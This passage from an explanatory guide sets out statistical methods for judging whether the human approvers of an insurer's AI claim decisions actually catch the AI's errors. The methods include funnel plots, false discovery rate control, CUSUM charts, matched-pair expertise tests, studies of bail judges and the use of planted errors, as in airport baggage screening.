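for 95% of equally good approvers, and at 1 ± 3.09 / √E for 99.8%. For small E, the limits should come from the Poisson distribution itself. The curves start far apart and converge as E grows, which gives the plot its shape.

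The plot doesn't rank approvers, so it doesn't encourage anyone to treat the difference between 14th and 15th place as meaningful. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a software guide, notes that healthcare monitoring adapted the idea from meta-analysis, where researchers combine clinical trials of different sizes. Cleo has an O/E of 2.5 and an E of 4, which puts her outside the 95% limit but inside the 99.8% limit. If she had the same ratio on 3,000 claims, she would be far outside both.

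With very large numbers, funnel plots have the opposite problem, because even a small excess that could easily come from slightly harder claims falls outside the limits. At E = 400, for example, an O/E of 1.12 is outside the 95% limit. If many approvers fall outside the limits, the limits are most likely too narrow. Statisticians use the term overdispersion when results vary more than chance and the recorded case mix can explain.

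To measure it, the insurer can calculate *z* = (O − E) / √E for each approver and average the squares of these values. If only chance is at work, the average, φ, is about 1. There are two common corrections. The multiplicative one widens all the limits by a factor of √φ. The additive one assumes that normal approvers' true ratios vary with a standard deviation of τ, and places the 95% limits at

1 ± 1.96 × √(1/E + τ²)

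| Expected errors | Upper 95% limit, chance only | Multiplicative, φ = 2 | Additive, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| 400 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.40 |

The additive correction seems more suitable for approvers, because unrecorded differences between their claims don't average out as they handle more of them. If Ben always gets the most awkward fire claims, his caseload will still be unusually awkward after ten thousand of them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the use of funnel plots for comparing institutions in 2005. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study of his work from REF, the UK's assessment of university research, explains that allowing for the inevitable limits of risk adjustment makes the funnel's edges nearly parallel instead of closing.

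Correcting for overdispersion can change the verdict on many providers. Nguyen and colleagues describe a comparison of 6,188 American dialysis facilities by how often patients' haemoglobin was outside the target range. A model that ignored overdispersion flagged 1,005 facilities as worse than the national norm, and one that allowed for it flagged 772. *Stafford Hospital*, published in *Significance*, likewise reports that two ways of setting limits for English hospitals' death rates led to clearly different numbers of outliers.

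Widening the limits can hide the misconduct that the insurer is looking for, because that misconduct may be causing the extra variation. Suppose 10 of 200 approvers never look at their files, and each has an expected count of 12 and an O/E of 2.5. Even if chance explains everyone else's results, those 10 people raise φ to about 2.4, so a multiplicative correction would widen the limits by more than half. Statisticians usually reduce the influence of the most extreme results before estimating φ. That would not help if half the staff were rubber-stamping, and only examining the files could show whether the variation came from the claims or the people.

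### Testing 200 approvers at once

Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 200 approvers rubber-stamp and the other 190 work normally. The insurer's test flags 60% of the rubber-stampers (its power) and 5% of the others (its false-positive rate). On average it flags 6 rubber-stampers and 9.5 normal approvers, so only 39% of the flags are right.

As with long runs of approvals, the share of flags that are right depends on how common rubber-stamping is, so a 5% chance of flagging a good approver doesn't mean that 95% of flags are right.

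| Rubber-stampers among 200 approvers | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | 9.5 | 39% |
| 50 | 30 | 7.5 | 80% |

Testing everyone every month increases the number of false flags. Over a year, 200 approvers would undergo 2,400 tests, and a 5% false-positive rate would produce around 120 false flags even if nobody had done anything wrong.

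One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests so that there will probably be no false flags. With 200 approvers, it would flag only those with a *p*-value of 0.00025 or less. The *p*-value here is the chance that an approver as good as the reference group would pass at least as many errors. Cleo's is 0.0081, so she would not be flagged, and neither would most rubber-stampers with her caseload.

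False discovery rate control is less strict. It limits the share of flags that are false, on average, to a level the insurer chooses. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the insurer sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cut-off, which is its rank times the chosen level divided by the number of approvers. For a level of 10% and 200 approvers, the top of the list might look like this:

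| Rank | *p*-value | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | No |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | No |
| 6 | 0.0081 | 0.0030 | No |

The insurer finds the lowest row with a "yes" and flags everyone down to that row. If no later row qualifies, it flags four people, including the approver ranked third, who narrowly missed her own cut-off. The insurer would flag an approver with Cleo's *p*-value if at least 16 colleagues had results as extreme as hers, because so many extreme results would suggest that luck was not the only cause.

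The 10% is a long-run average, and a single month can be much worse. If a faulty AI update gives many approvers extra errors at once, many false flags can appear together. The procedure also counts a flag as false only if the approver's expected errors were estimated correctly and she was unlucky. A flag on someone whose claims were harder in a way nobody recorded therefore counts as a true discovery.

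Even if the 10% is calculated perfectly, one flagged person in ten may have done nothing unusual. An insurer could accept that when choosing whose files to reread, but hardly when choosing whom to dismiss. Healthcare regulators have moved towards using data to decide what to examine. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a "risk-based" approach that aims to target inspections and spare institutions unnecessary ones.

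### What happens after a flag

People flagged for an unusually bad result tend to do better next time even if nothing changes, an effect called regression to the mean. A very high error count usually reflects both a high true error rate and some bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

The shrunken estimate shows how large the improvement should be. The approver who passed 3 errors in 100 claims has an estimated true rate of 1.4%, so she should pass about 1.4 errors in her next 100. If her manager sends her on a course first, the course will seem to have cut her errors by more than half. A manager who gives a stern warning instead will see the same improvement and may conclude that warnings work. Praise for a perfect record will seem to do harm, because the people who receive it will on average pass more errors afterwards.

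To find out whether the course works, the insurer could train a randomly chosen half of the flagged approvers first and compare them with the other half over the same months. Both halves will regress to the mean, so any difference between them would come from the course or from chance.

Regression to the mean also makes a second test valuable. Suppose the insurer waits for new claims from the 15.5 people flagged in the earlier example and repeats the test. It will flag about 3.6 of the 6 rubber-stampers again but only about 0.5 of the 9.5 normal approvers, so 88% of the repeated flags will be right. But requiring two flags will miss more than 6 of the original 10 rubber-stampers.

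The second test must use new claims, because if the insurer looks harder at the claims that led to the flag, it will only find more errors in a set it chose for having many. New claims protect against bad luck, but not against the approver being given harder cases.

### Monitoring with cumulative-sum charts

An annual comparison can leave a problem unnoticed for months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can raise an alarm sooner because it updates an approver's score after every case. This kind of monitoring flagged Harold Shipman when applied retrospectively.

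Suppose a normal approver passes errors on 1% of claims, and the insurer wants to notice if someone's rate doubles to 2%. It can use a value halfway between the two:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 1 if the claim is a passed error − 0.015)

For a normal approver, 100 claims add 1 point on average and subtract 1.5, so her score keeps falling back to zero. For an approver who passes errors on 2% of claims, 100 claims add 2 points on average and subtract 1.5, so the score drifts upwards. If claims differ in difficulty, the insurer can replace the 0.015 subtracted for each claim with 1.5 times the expected chance of a passed error on that claim.

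The score can't fall below zero, so an approver's good year can't hide a later bad one. Harrison and colleagues describe a related chart from heart surgery, the variable life-adjusted display, which plots the running difference between expected and observed deaths. The chart is easy to read, but it has no floor, so a surgeon's past successes can offset recent failures.

The insurer has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. The figures below are approximate averages for approvers whose scores start at zero.

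| | Alarm at 5 | Alarm at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims until the alarm for someone whose rate has doubled | 750 | 1,350 |
| Claims until a false alarm for a normal approver | 14,000 | 149,000 |
| Time between false alarms among 200 normal approvers, at 40 claims a day each | Under 2 working days | 19 working days |

With the alarm at 5, a normal approver would go about 350 working days between false alarms. That may be acceptable to the manager of a small team, but a department of 200 would investigate an innocent person every other working day. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that continuous monitoring leads to more frequent reviews of surgeons who are performing normally, though they think such reflection should be encouraged. That is reasonable if an alarm leads to a conversation, but approvers would probably object if they had to defend their jobs after each one.

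The chart's speed also depends on how quickly errors are discovered. An approver who handles 40 claims a day gets through 750 in 19 working days, but half of the insurer's discovered errors surface more than a year after approval. If the insurer instead audited a random 2% of each approver's claims, it would take nearly four years to audit 750 per approver. Planting known errors in the queue would produce results much faster.

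## How can one test whether an approver's decisions add anything to the AI's output?

Comparing an approver with her colleagues can miss a failure they all share, because if nobody catches anything, everyone looks average. The insurer can also check whether her decisions contain any information about the AI's mistakes that isn't already in the AI's output and the log. If they don't, overriding the AI at random, at the same rate, would work as well as her review.

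### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this called ExpertTest. It tries to refute a null hypothesis,

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's decision, and X is everything on record that an algorithm could use. The formula means that once X is known, the decision reveals nothing more about the outcome. At the insurer, Y is whether the AI's output was wrong, Ŷ is whether the approver overrode it, and X might be the claim type, AI confidence and model version. The null hypothesis then implies that J is zero among claims with the same recorded features.

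The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly so.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the mistakes in the resulting synthetic record. For an approver, these are passed errors and false overrides.
4. Repeat the coin tosses and the count many times, such as 1,000.
5. Find the share of synthetic records with fewer mistakes than the real one, tossing a coin to settle ties. This share is, very nearly, the *p*-value.

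If the approver's decisions are unrelated to the AI's errors, swapping her decisions between matching claims should make no systematic difference, so her real record should look like one of the synthetic, reshuffled ones. If she usually overrode the claim the AI got wrong, almost any reshuffling will make her record worse.

| Pair of matching claims | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|
| She made the same decision on both | None |
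| She overrode one, but the AI was right on both or wrong on both | None |
| She overrode the one where the AI was wrong | Two more mistakes |
| She overrode the one where the AI was right | Two fewer mistakes |

The insurer can learn only from the pairs in the last two rows. For yes-or-no decisions, it therefore tests whether the approver got more of these pairs right than coin tosses would.

The insurer can run the test without building a rival algorithm. But Alur and colleagues warn that their procedure works poorly with large numbers of features, and an AI that reads letters and photographs uses thousands. They mention a simpler version in which X is only the algorithm's prediction. The insurer could apply this version by matching claims on the AI's proposal and confidence, which would test whether the approver adds anything to that particular AI's output.

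### Doctors in an emergency department

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates these patients on nine characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within that time.

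The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and by this standard 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule of admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, but it would have sent home over a quarter of the patients who needed care, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

| Pairs of patients | Informative pairs the doctors got right | Informative pairs they got wrong | *p*-value |
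|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Under 0.001 |

The patients in each of these pairs were identical on the nine characteristics, so the doctors must have used other information. They may have considered whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. The doctors therefore added information even though a simple rule could be more accurate overall. An approver can likewise reject too many correct outputs and still notice things the AI misses.

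The decision to admit may have partly caused the outcome, since a patient at home can't receive urgent treatment on a ward. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small in their study, because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment and the data included readmissions. The result also applies to the doctors as a group, so some of them may have added nothing.

In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah replace identical pairs with larger groups of cases that no algorithm of a chosen kind can tell apart, and check whether human judgement helps within each group. On one X-ray task, doctors did not outperform the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The method identifies such patients in advance, so an insurer could use it to decide which claims need a human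 approver.

### What a negative result means

ExpertTest can show that an approver adds information, but not that an approver adds none. Carl approves everything unread, so every swap exchanges one approval for another, all the synthetic records tie with the real one, and his *p*-value is about 0.5. Dina, who reads everything but can't see the evidence, and Elif, who isn't allowed to override, get much the same result if they approve everything too.

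For example, the emergency doctors' *p*-value was above the usual 0.05 limit with 100 pairs, and a careless reader might have concluded that they added nothing. The same doctors passed the test easily with 250 pairs.

An approver who seldom overrides the AI produces few informative pairs. The next table gives the average number of informative pairs from 1,000 claims, assuming that each claim is paired only with claims of the same type and that the insurer knows whether the AI was right on every claim.

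| Detection rate / false override rate | Complex claims | Routine claims |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 5% | 53 | 5.8 |
| 33% / 1% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 12% / 0.1% | 11 | 1.2 |
| 0% / 0% | 0 | 0 |

An approver needs at least about five informative pairs, all in her favour, for a convincing result, since five coin tosses all come up heads 3% of the time. The approver in the third row would need about 4,200 routine claims to produce five such pairs, and someone would have to check the AI's output on every claim.

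ExpertTest can also give a negative result for an approver with a high J. Suppose an approver handles equal numbers of routine and complex claims, and she approves every routine one and overrides every complex one without opening a file. She catches 91% of the AI's errors and rejects 48% of its correct outputs, for a J of 0.43. ExpertTest finds no evidence of expertise because she treats matching claims identically. That result is correct, since a simple rule based on claim type would produce the same decisions.

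A positive result can mislead too, if the insurer pools several approvers. Suppose Ben overrides 20% of his claims at random and Ana overrides 2% of hers, and the team leader sends Ben the hardest fire claims without recording their difficulty. When one of Ben's claims is paired with one of Ana's, the AI is more likely to be wrong about Ben's, and Ben's is also more likely to be overridden, so his random overrides look like expertise. The insurer can avoid this by pairing only claims handled by the same approver. It should also avoid treating an override as proof that the AI was wrong, because then every approver who overrides anything will appear to have expertise.

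### When the decision changes the outcome

Alur and colleagues' test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted it to college advising, where decisions are meant to affect the outcome. Advisers at Georgia State University used software that flagged students at risk, and logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. The researchers matched students on the administrative data available to an algorithm, such as school grades and family finances, and swapped the advisers' actions between the matched students. After exclusions, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

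Five kinds of help were linked to students' grades or to whether they re-enrolled. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' actions were "potentially expertly targeted". This estimate is generous because it counts every use of those five kinds of help. The *p*-values were also only just below 0.05 after correction for multiple tests.

Three of the five were associated with worse grades. The help may have done harm, or advisers may have given it to students whose troubles the software couldn't detect. Students who asked for help with their timetable may also have been planning to return anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on features, actions and outcomes alone can't settle such questions, so they also read the advisers' notes. The notes mentioned personal circumstances, money problems and career goals, which supports the idea that advisers used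 information the software lacked.

The insurer faces a milder version of this problem. What the approver does after seeing the AI's proposal doesn't change whether it was wrong, but may affect whether anyone finds out. If she phones a customer to explain a mistaken refusal, the customer may be less likely to appeal, so a count of appeals could miss the error. Auditing the original file avoids this problem.

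### Assigning cases at random

The insurer could make approvers much easier to compare by assigning claims at random. Each approver's claims would then be equally hard on average, even in ways nobody recorded, which no statistical adjustment can guarantee. Cleo would receive complex claims, and Ben would no longer get all the awkward fire claims.

Approvers would still receive different numbers of AI errors by chance. If half the claims in the pool are complex, the AI is wrong on 5.5% overall, so an approver with 1,000 claims receives 55 errors on average. Two approvers could easily receive 48 and 62. With 10,000 claims each, they would average 550 errors, and their totals would differ by more than 63 only about one time in 20.

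The insurer should check that claims were assigned to approvers at random by comparing features fixed before assignment, such as claim type and AI confidence, across approvers. Testing each approver separately at the 5% level would flag about 10 out of 200 even if assignment was random. A better test is to calculate how many standard errors each approver's share of complex claims is from the overall share, then square these distances and average them. The average should be about 1, and with 200 approvers anything above 1.2 is suspicious.

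That check covers only recorded features, so someone should also look at what happens after claims are assigned. If approvers can skip a claim, return it to the queue or pass it to a friend, the claims they decide aren't a random sample. The log should therefore record who first received each claim.

Assignment is often random only within limits. An approver who works nights can't receive a claim that the insurer assigns at noon, so the insurer should compare people within the same shift. The insurer may also have good reasons not to send a disputed house fire to a newcomer. It could randomly assign each kind of claim only among people qualified to handle it, or it could randomly assign a tenth of all claims and route the rest as before. With the second option, an approver who handles 40 claims a day would receive only about four random ones, and would need most of a year to collect the 924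 that gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier example.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Even perfect random assignment doesn't reveal what would have happened if the approver had decided differently. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether a judge's bail decisions improve on an algorithm's. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 7 go on to break the rules, as do 3 of the 10 whom only the judge released. The judge's misconduct rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The 10 people whom only the algorithm would have released are in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have broken the rules. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere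 from about 9% to 21%, so the judge might have done better or worse than the algorithm.

The insurer can escape the problem more easily than a court or bank, because it can reinvestigate a claim whichever way the approver decided.

### Bail judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around the selective labels problem for judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judge could override it for any reason. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. "Misconduct" meant failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended.

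A strict judge may have a low misconduct rate simply because she releases only the safest defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 75% of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskier, but preferred to release fewer people, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

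The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases almost at random among the judges on a shift. They checked that defendants' recorded characteristics didn't differ systematically between judges after allowing for shift and time. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. They repeated the procedure for defendants below various risk scores to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

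Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm, with a standard error of 0.5. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues repeat these two figures in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. They also found that 69% of the judges did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random, but this figure is much less certain because its standard error is 14 points.

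The released defendants' actual misconduct rate was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. So the people the judges detained seem to have been safer, on average, than those they released.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded features, but they used other information differently. The bad judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's serious violent offence. In a survey, they also put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the good judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

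The results depend on several assumptions, including that extending the line to 100% gives the right answer. This is plausible because many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If they had not used random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any figure from 0% to 98%.

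The test also works only if the judges were trying to achieve the outcome the researchers measured. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to costlier offences. An insurance approver may have several legitimate aims, such as paying the right amount, detecting fraud and treating a bereaved customer decently. If the insurer measured only overpayments, an approver who cared about all three might look unskilled.

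Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the bad ones, although the average judge had over 600 cases. Even their "high-skill" group includes judges with up to a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm. Skill did persist, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict those in the second half. But an employer with similar data could conclude that most of its approvers add nothing and still not know which ones.

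In this comparison, a judge who followed the algorithm's ranking without reading any files would have matched the algorithm, and so done better than 90% of her colleagues. Measuring whether decisions improve on the AI is therefore a poor way to catch rubber-stamping. Carl would score zero, which is higher than the score of any conscientious approver whose overrides do more harm than good.

### Separating skill from willingness to override

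Two approvers with similar claims may override the AI at different rates because one has a lower threshold for overriding or because one is better at spotting errors. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) use evidence from radiologists to study this problem in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They point out that standard methods attribute differences in decisions on similar cases entirely to preferences, while their framework allows diagnostic skill to vary too. When cases are assigned almost at random, the data can narrow down both skill and preferences but can't determine them exactly.

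The insurer can use the same reasoning. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 complex claims to each of three approvers and eventually discovers every error they passed. Each approver receives about 100 AI errors, so the insurer can subtract the errors she passed from 100 to estimate how many she detected. It can then subtract that estimate from her total overrides to estimate her false overrides.

| | Typical approver | Approver who overrides readily | Less skilled approver |
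|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 105 | 265 | 150 |
| Passed errors | 40 | 15 | 50 |
| Estimated errors detected | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| Estimated false overrides | 45 | 180 | 100 |

The approver who overrides readily passes fewer errors than the typical approver but rejects four times as many correct outputs. A lower threshold for overriding can explain both differences even if the two are equally skilled. The less skilled approver also overrides more often than the typical one but passes more errors. If their claims are similar, a different threshold alone cannot explain that result, so her skill must be lower.

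The bail judges showed a similar pattern. If they had differed only in leniency, those who released more people should have had higher rates of defendant misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues found no such relationship.

The subtraction is too imprecise for an approver who rarely overrides the AI. The number of AI errors among 1,000 random complex claims can easily be 19 above or below the expected 100. An approver who makes only 10 overrides can catch at most 10 errors, which is smaller than that uncertainty.

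### Hiring managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied the introduction of a job test at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. According to an early abstract by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the test was introduced at different times across 131 locations. Managers received each applicant's test result but could overrule it. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often than others with similar applicant pools made worse hires on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could improve worker quality by limiting managers' discretion.

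This finding is a reason not to tell approvers to override more often just to prove they are paying attention. But the comparison depends on the applicant pools being similar, and there is still no record of how rejected applicants would have performed (the selective labels problem). The finding is also an average across managers, so a particular manager who often overrules the test may have good reasons.

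The link that Hoffman and colleagues found doesn't show that managers who rarely overruled the test were reading the applications. It also may not hold in other kinds of work, since the bail judges' override rates didn't predict their skill in either direction.

### Approvers who seldom override

When an approver rarely overrides the AI, the insurer can learn more by checking those overrides than by comparing her overall results with the AI's. Suppose she overrides the AI on 10 of 1,000 complex claims, and an audit of just those 10 files finds that the AI was wrong on 5. Ten claims picked at random would include one AI error on average, and would include five or more less than 0.2% of the time. She evidently noticed something about the claims she overrode.

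Her effect would be very hard to detect in the overall results. Catching 5 of about 100 errors lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.5%, a much smaller change than the chance variation between two random sets of 1,000 claims.

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a claims approver's overrides add anything to the AI's output. It should compare how often the AI was wrong on the claims she overrode with how often it was wrong on approved claims of the same type and confidence score, rather than on all complex claims. If she simply overrides the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, half of them might be wrong even if she never opens a file.

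Even a good result would say little about the other 990 claims, most of which she may have signed unread.

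## Can planted errors and blind second reviews measure an approver directly?

While the AI's errors are hidden among the claims an approver signed, nobody can tell how well she looked for them. The insurer can instead put claims with a known wrong output, called planted errors, into her queue and record whether she overrides them. It already knows the right answers, so it doesn't have to wait for appeals. It can also give every approver the same test, so nobody can object that a colleague's claims were easier.

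### How much a short test can show

An approver whose detection rate is *d* misses all of *k* planted errors with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. If she has just missed them all, the highest detection rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

This upper bound is 26% after 10 planted errors and 9.5% after 30. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how high an AI's error rate could still be after *k* of its drafts have all contained no errors.

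The AI is wrong on 1% of routine claims, so an approver has to review about 3,000 of them to encounter 30 natural errors, meaning mistakes the AI made by itself. Someone then has to recheck all 3,000 claims to identify those errors.

Missing every planted error is strong evidence of poor reviewing even on a short test, though a middling score is much weaker. If a typical approver catches 60% of planted errors, she will miss ten out of ten about once in 10,000 tests, so the insurer could test all 200 approvers, flag those who miss all ten, and expect to flag almost no one wrongly.

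| Planted errors caught | 95% range for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% |
| 18 of 30 | 41% to 77% |

The difficulty of the planted errors matters as much as their number. If competent colleagues catch only one planted error in ten, 35% of those colleagues will miss every error in a set of ten. The insurer therefore has to know how other people did on the same errors before it draws conclusions from one person's score.

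Planted errors can also distinguish between the three approvers with a J near zero, because the insurer chooses where to put the evidence. If the evidence is on the screen, Dina will find it, since she reads every page. If the insurer counts a request to override as a catch, Elif will pass too. Carl will miss every planted error because he never opens the file.

### Threat images at airports

The largest programme of this kind tests the people who inspect X-ray images of baggage. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle behind it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about industrial inspectors and people who monitor radar.

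In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, she inspects the same bag again without the false image. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the share of planted threats they detect, falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their hit rates.

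In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. Reliability rose with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, so a reliability of 0.9 would take about 390 images per screener. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for an individual.

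A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as a talent for spotting fake images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images. After the sample was weighted to match the airport's usual mix of hits and misses, 34% looked unrealistic. Some guns seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view where no terrorist would put them. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag. They conclude that hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find, but are still useful for comparing screeners.

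Airports can check whether planted images measure how well screeners detect threats by sending people through security with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' hit rates on planted images predicted their results in nearly 1,200 of these covert tests. They also cite an earlier study by other researchers that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

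Unreliable scores can produce a low correlation even if planted images measure the right skill. If two scores have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation between them will on average be no higher than √(*r*₁*r*₂), even if they measure the same ability. The screeners in the Buser study had about 2.5 covert tests each, which is far too few for a reliable individual score. The evidence that planted images predict real performance is encouraging, but it comes from visual searches, and approving a claim mostly involves reading.

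### Known answers in data annotation

Companies that pay online workers to label data use the same idea. They mix in items whose answers they already know and stop using workers who get too many wrong. Early versions of reCAPTCHA, which websites used to keep out automated visitors, showed two distorted words, only one of which had a known answer. Because visitors couldn't tell which word was the test, the system could give some weight to a visitor's reading of the other word if she typed the test word correctly.

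Known-answer items also cause problems in annotation. Workers who see the same items repeatedly learn to recognise them. Some of the "known" answers are wrong, so careful workers lose marks for being right. An insurer faces both problems and can't solve them with volume, because an approver needs 20 minutes for a complex claim, while an annotator may label hundreds of images in a day.

### Rare errors and vigilance

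Planting errors changes the conditions it is supposed to measure because it makes errors more common, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew attention to this low-prevalence effect. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

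*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

People are most likely to miss very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which people caught if they could correct their last answer. An insurer could copy this cheaply by letting approvers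 withdraw an approval within a few minutes of giving it.

Planted errors counteract the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T raised the students' detection rate on the original displays. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the insurer plants only mistyped sums, its approvers may become good at spotting them but miss as many misread policy clauses as before.

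Extra vigilance may also increase false overrides. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets increased both detections and false alarms.

The insurer therefore has to trade speed against disturbance. The next table assumes an approver who handles 40 routine claims a day.

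| Share of the queue that is planted | Working days to collect 30 planted errors | Working days to collect 100 | Share of outputs that are wrong, natural and planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 150 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 75 | 250 | 2% |
| 2% | 38 | 125 | 3% |
| 4% | 19 | 63 | 5% |

Even a 2% planting rate triples the share of wrong outputs. On complex claims, the same rate would raise that share only from 10% to about 12%, so it would disturb approvers much less.

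If the airport figures carried over to insurance, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take nearly two years of working days at a planting rate of 2%. The insurer can quickly identify an approver who catches none of the planted errors, but ranking approvers of similar ability takes much longer.

A test also measures an approver's performance only while it runs. An approver who does well this month, knowing that some claims are planted, may have been less careful when she signed the fire claim last year.

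### Designing the test

The insurer should copy the planted errors from mistakes the AI has really made, in roughly the same proportions, because the mix of errors can greatly change a reviewer's score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity into scientific papers, then measured how many of them AI reviewers found. On the astrophysics papers, one AI model with a simple prompt found 56% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the citation errors, so a tester could have given it almost any score in between by changing the mix. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their own mix may not match naturally occurring errors.

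A collection of past errors will contain too few subtle ones. The insurer can partly correct this by adding examples from random audits. It should also have specialists confirm that each planted output is wrong, without telling them which answer it expects.

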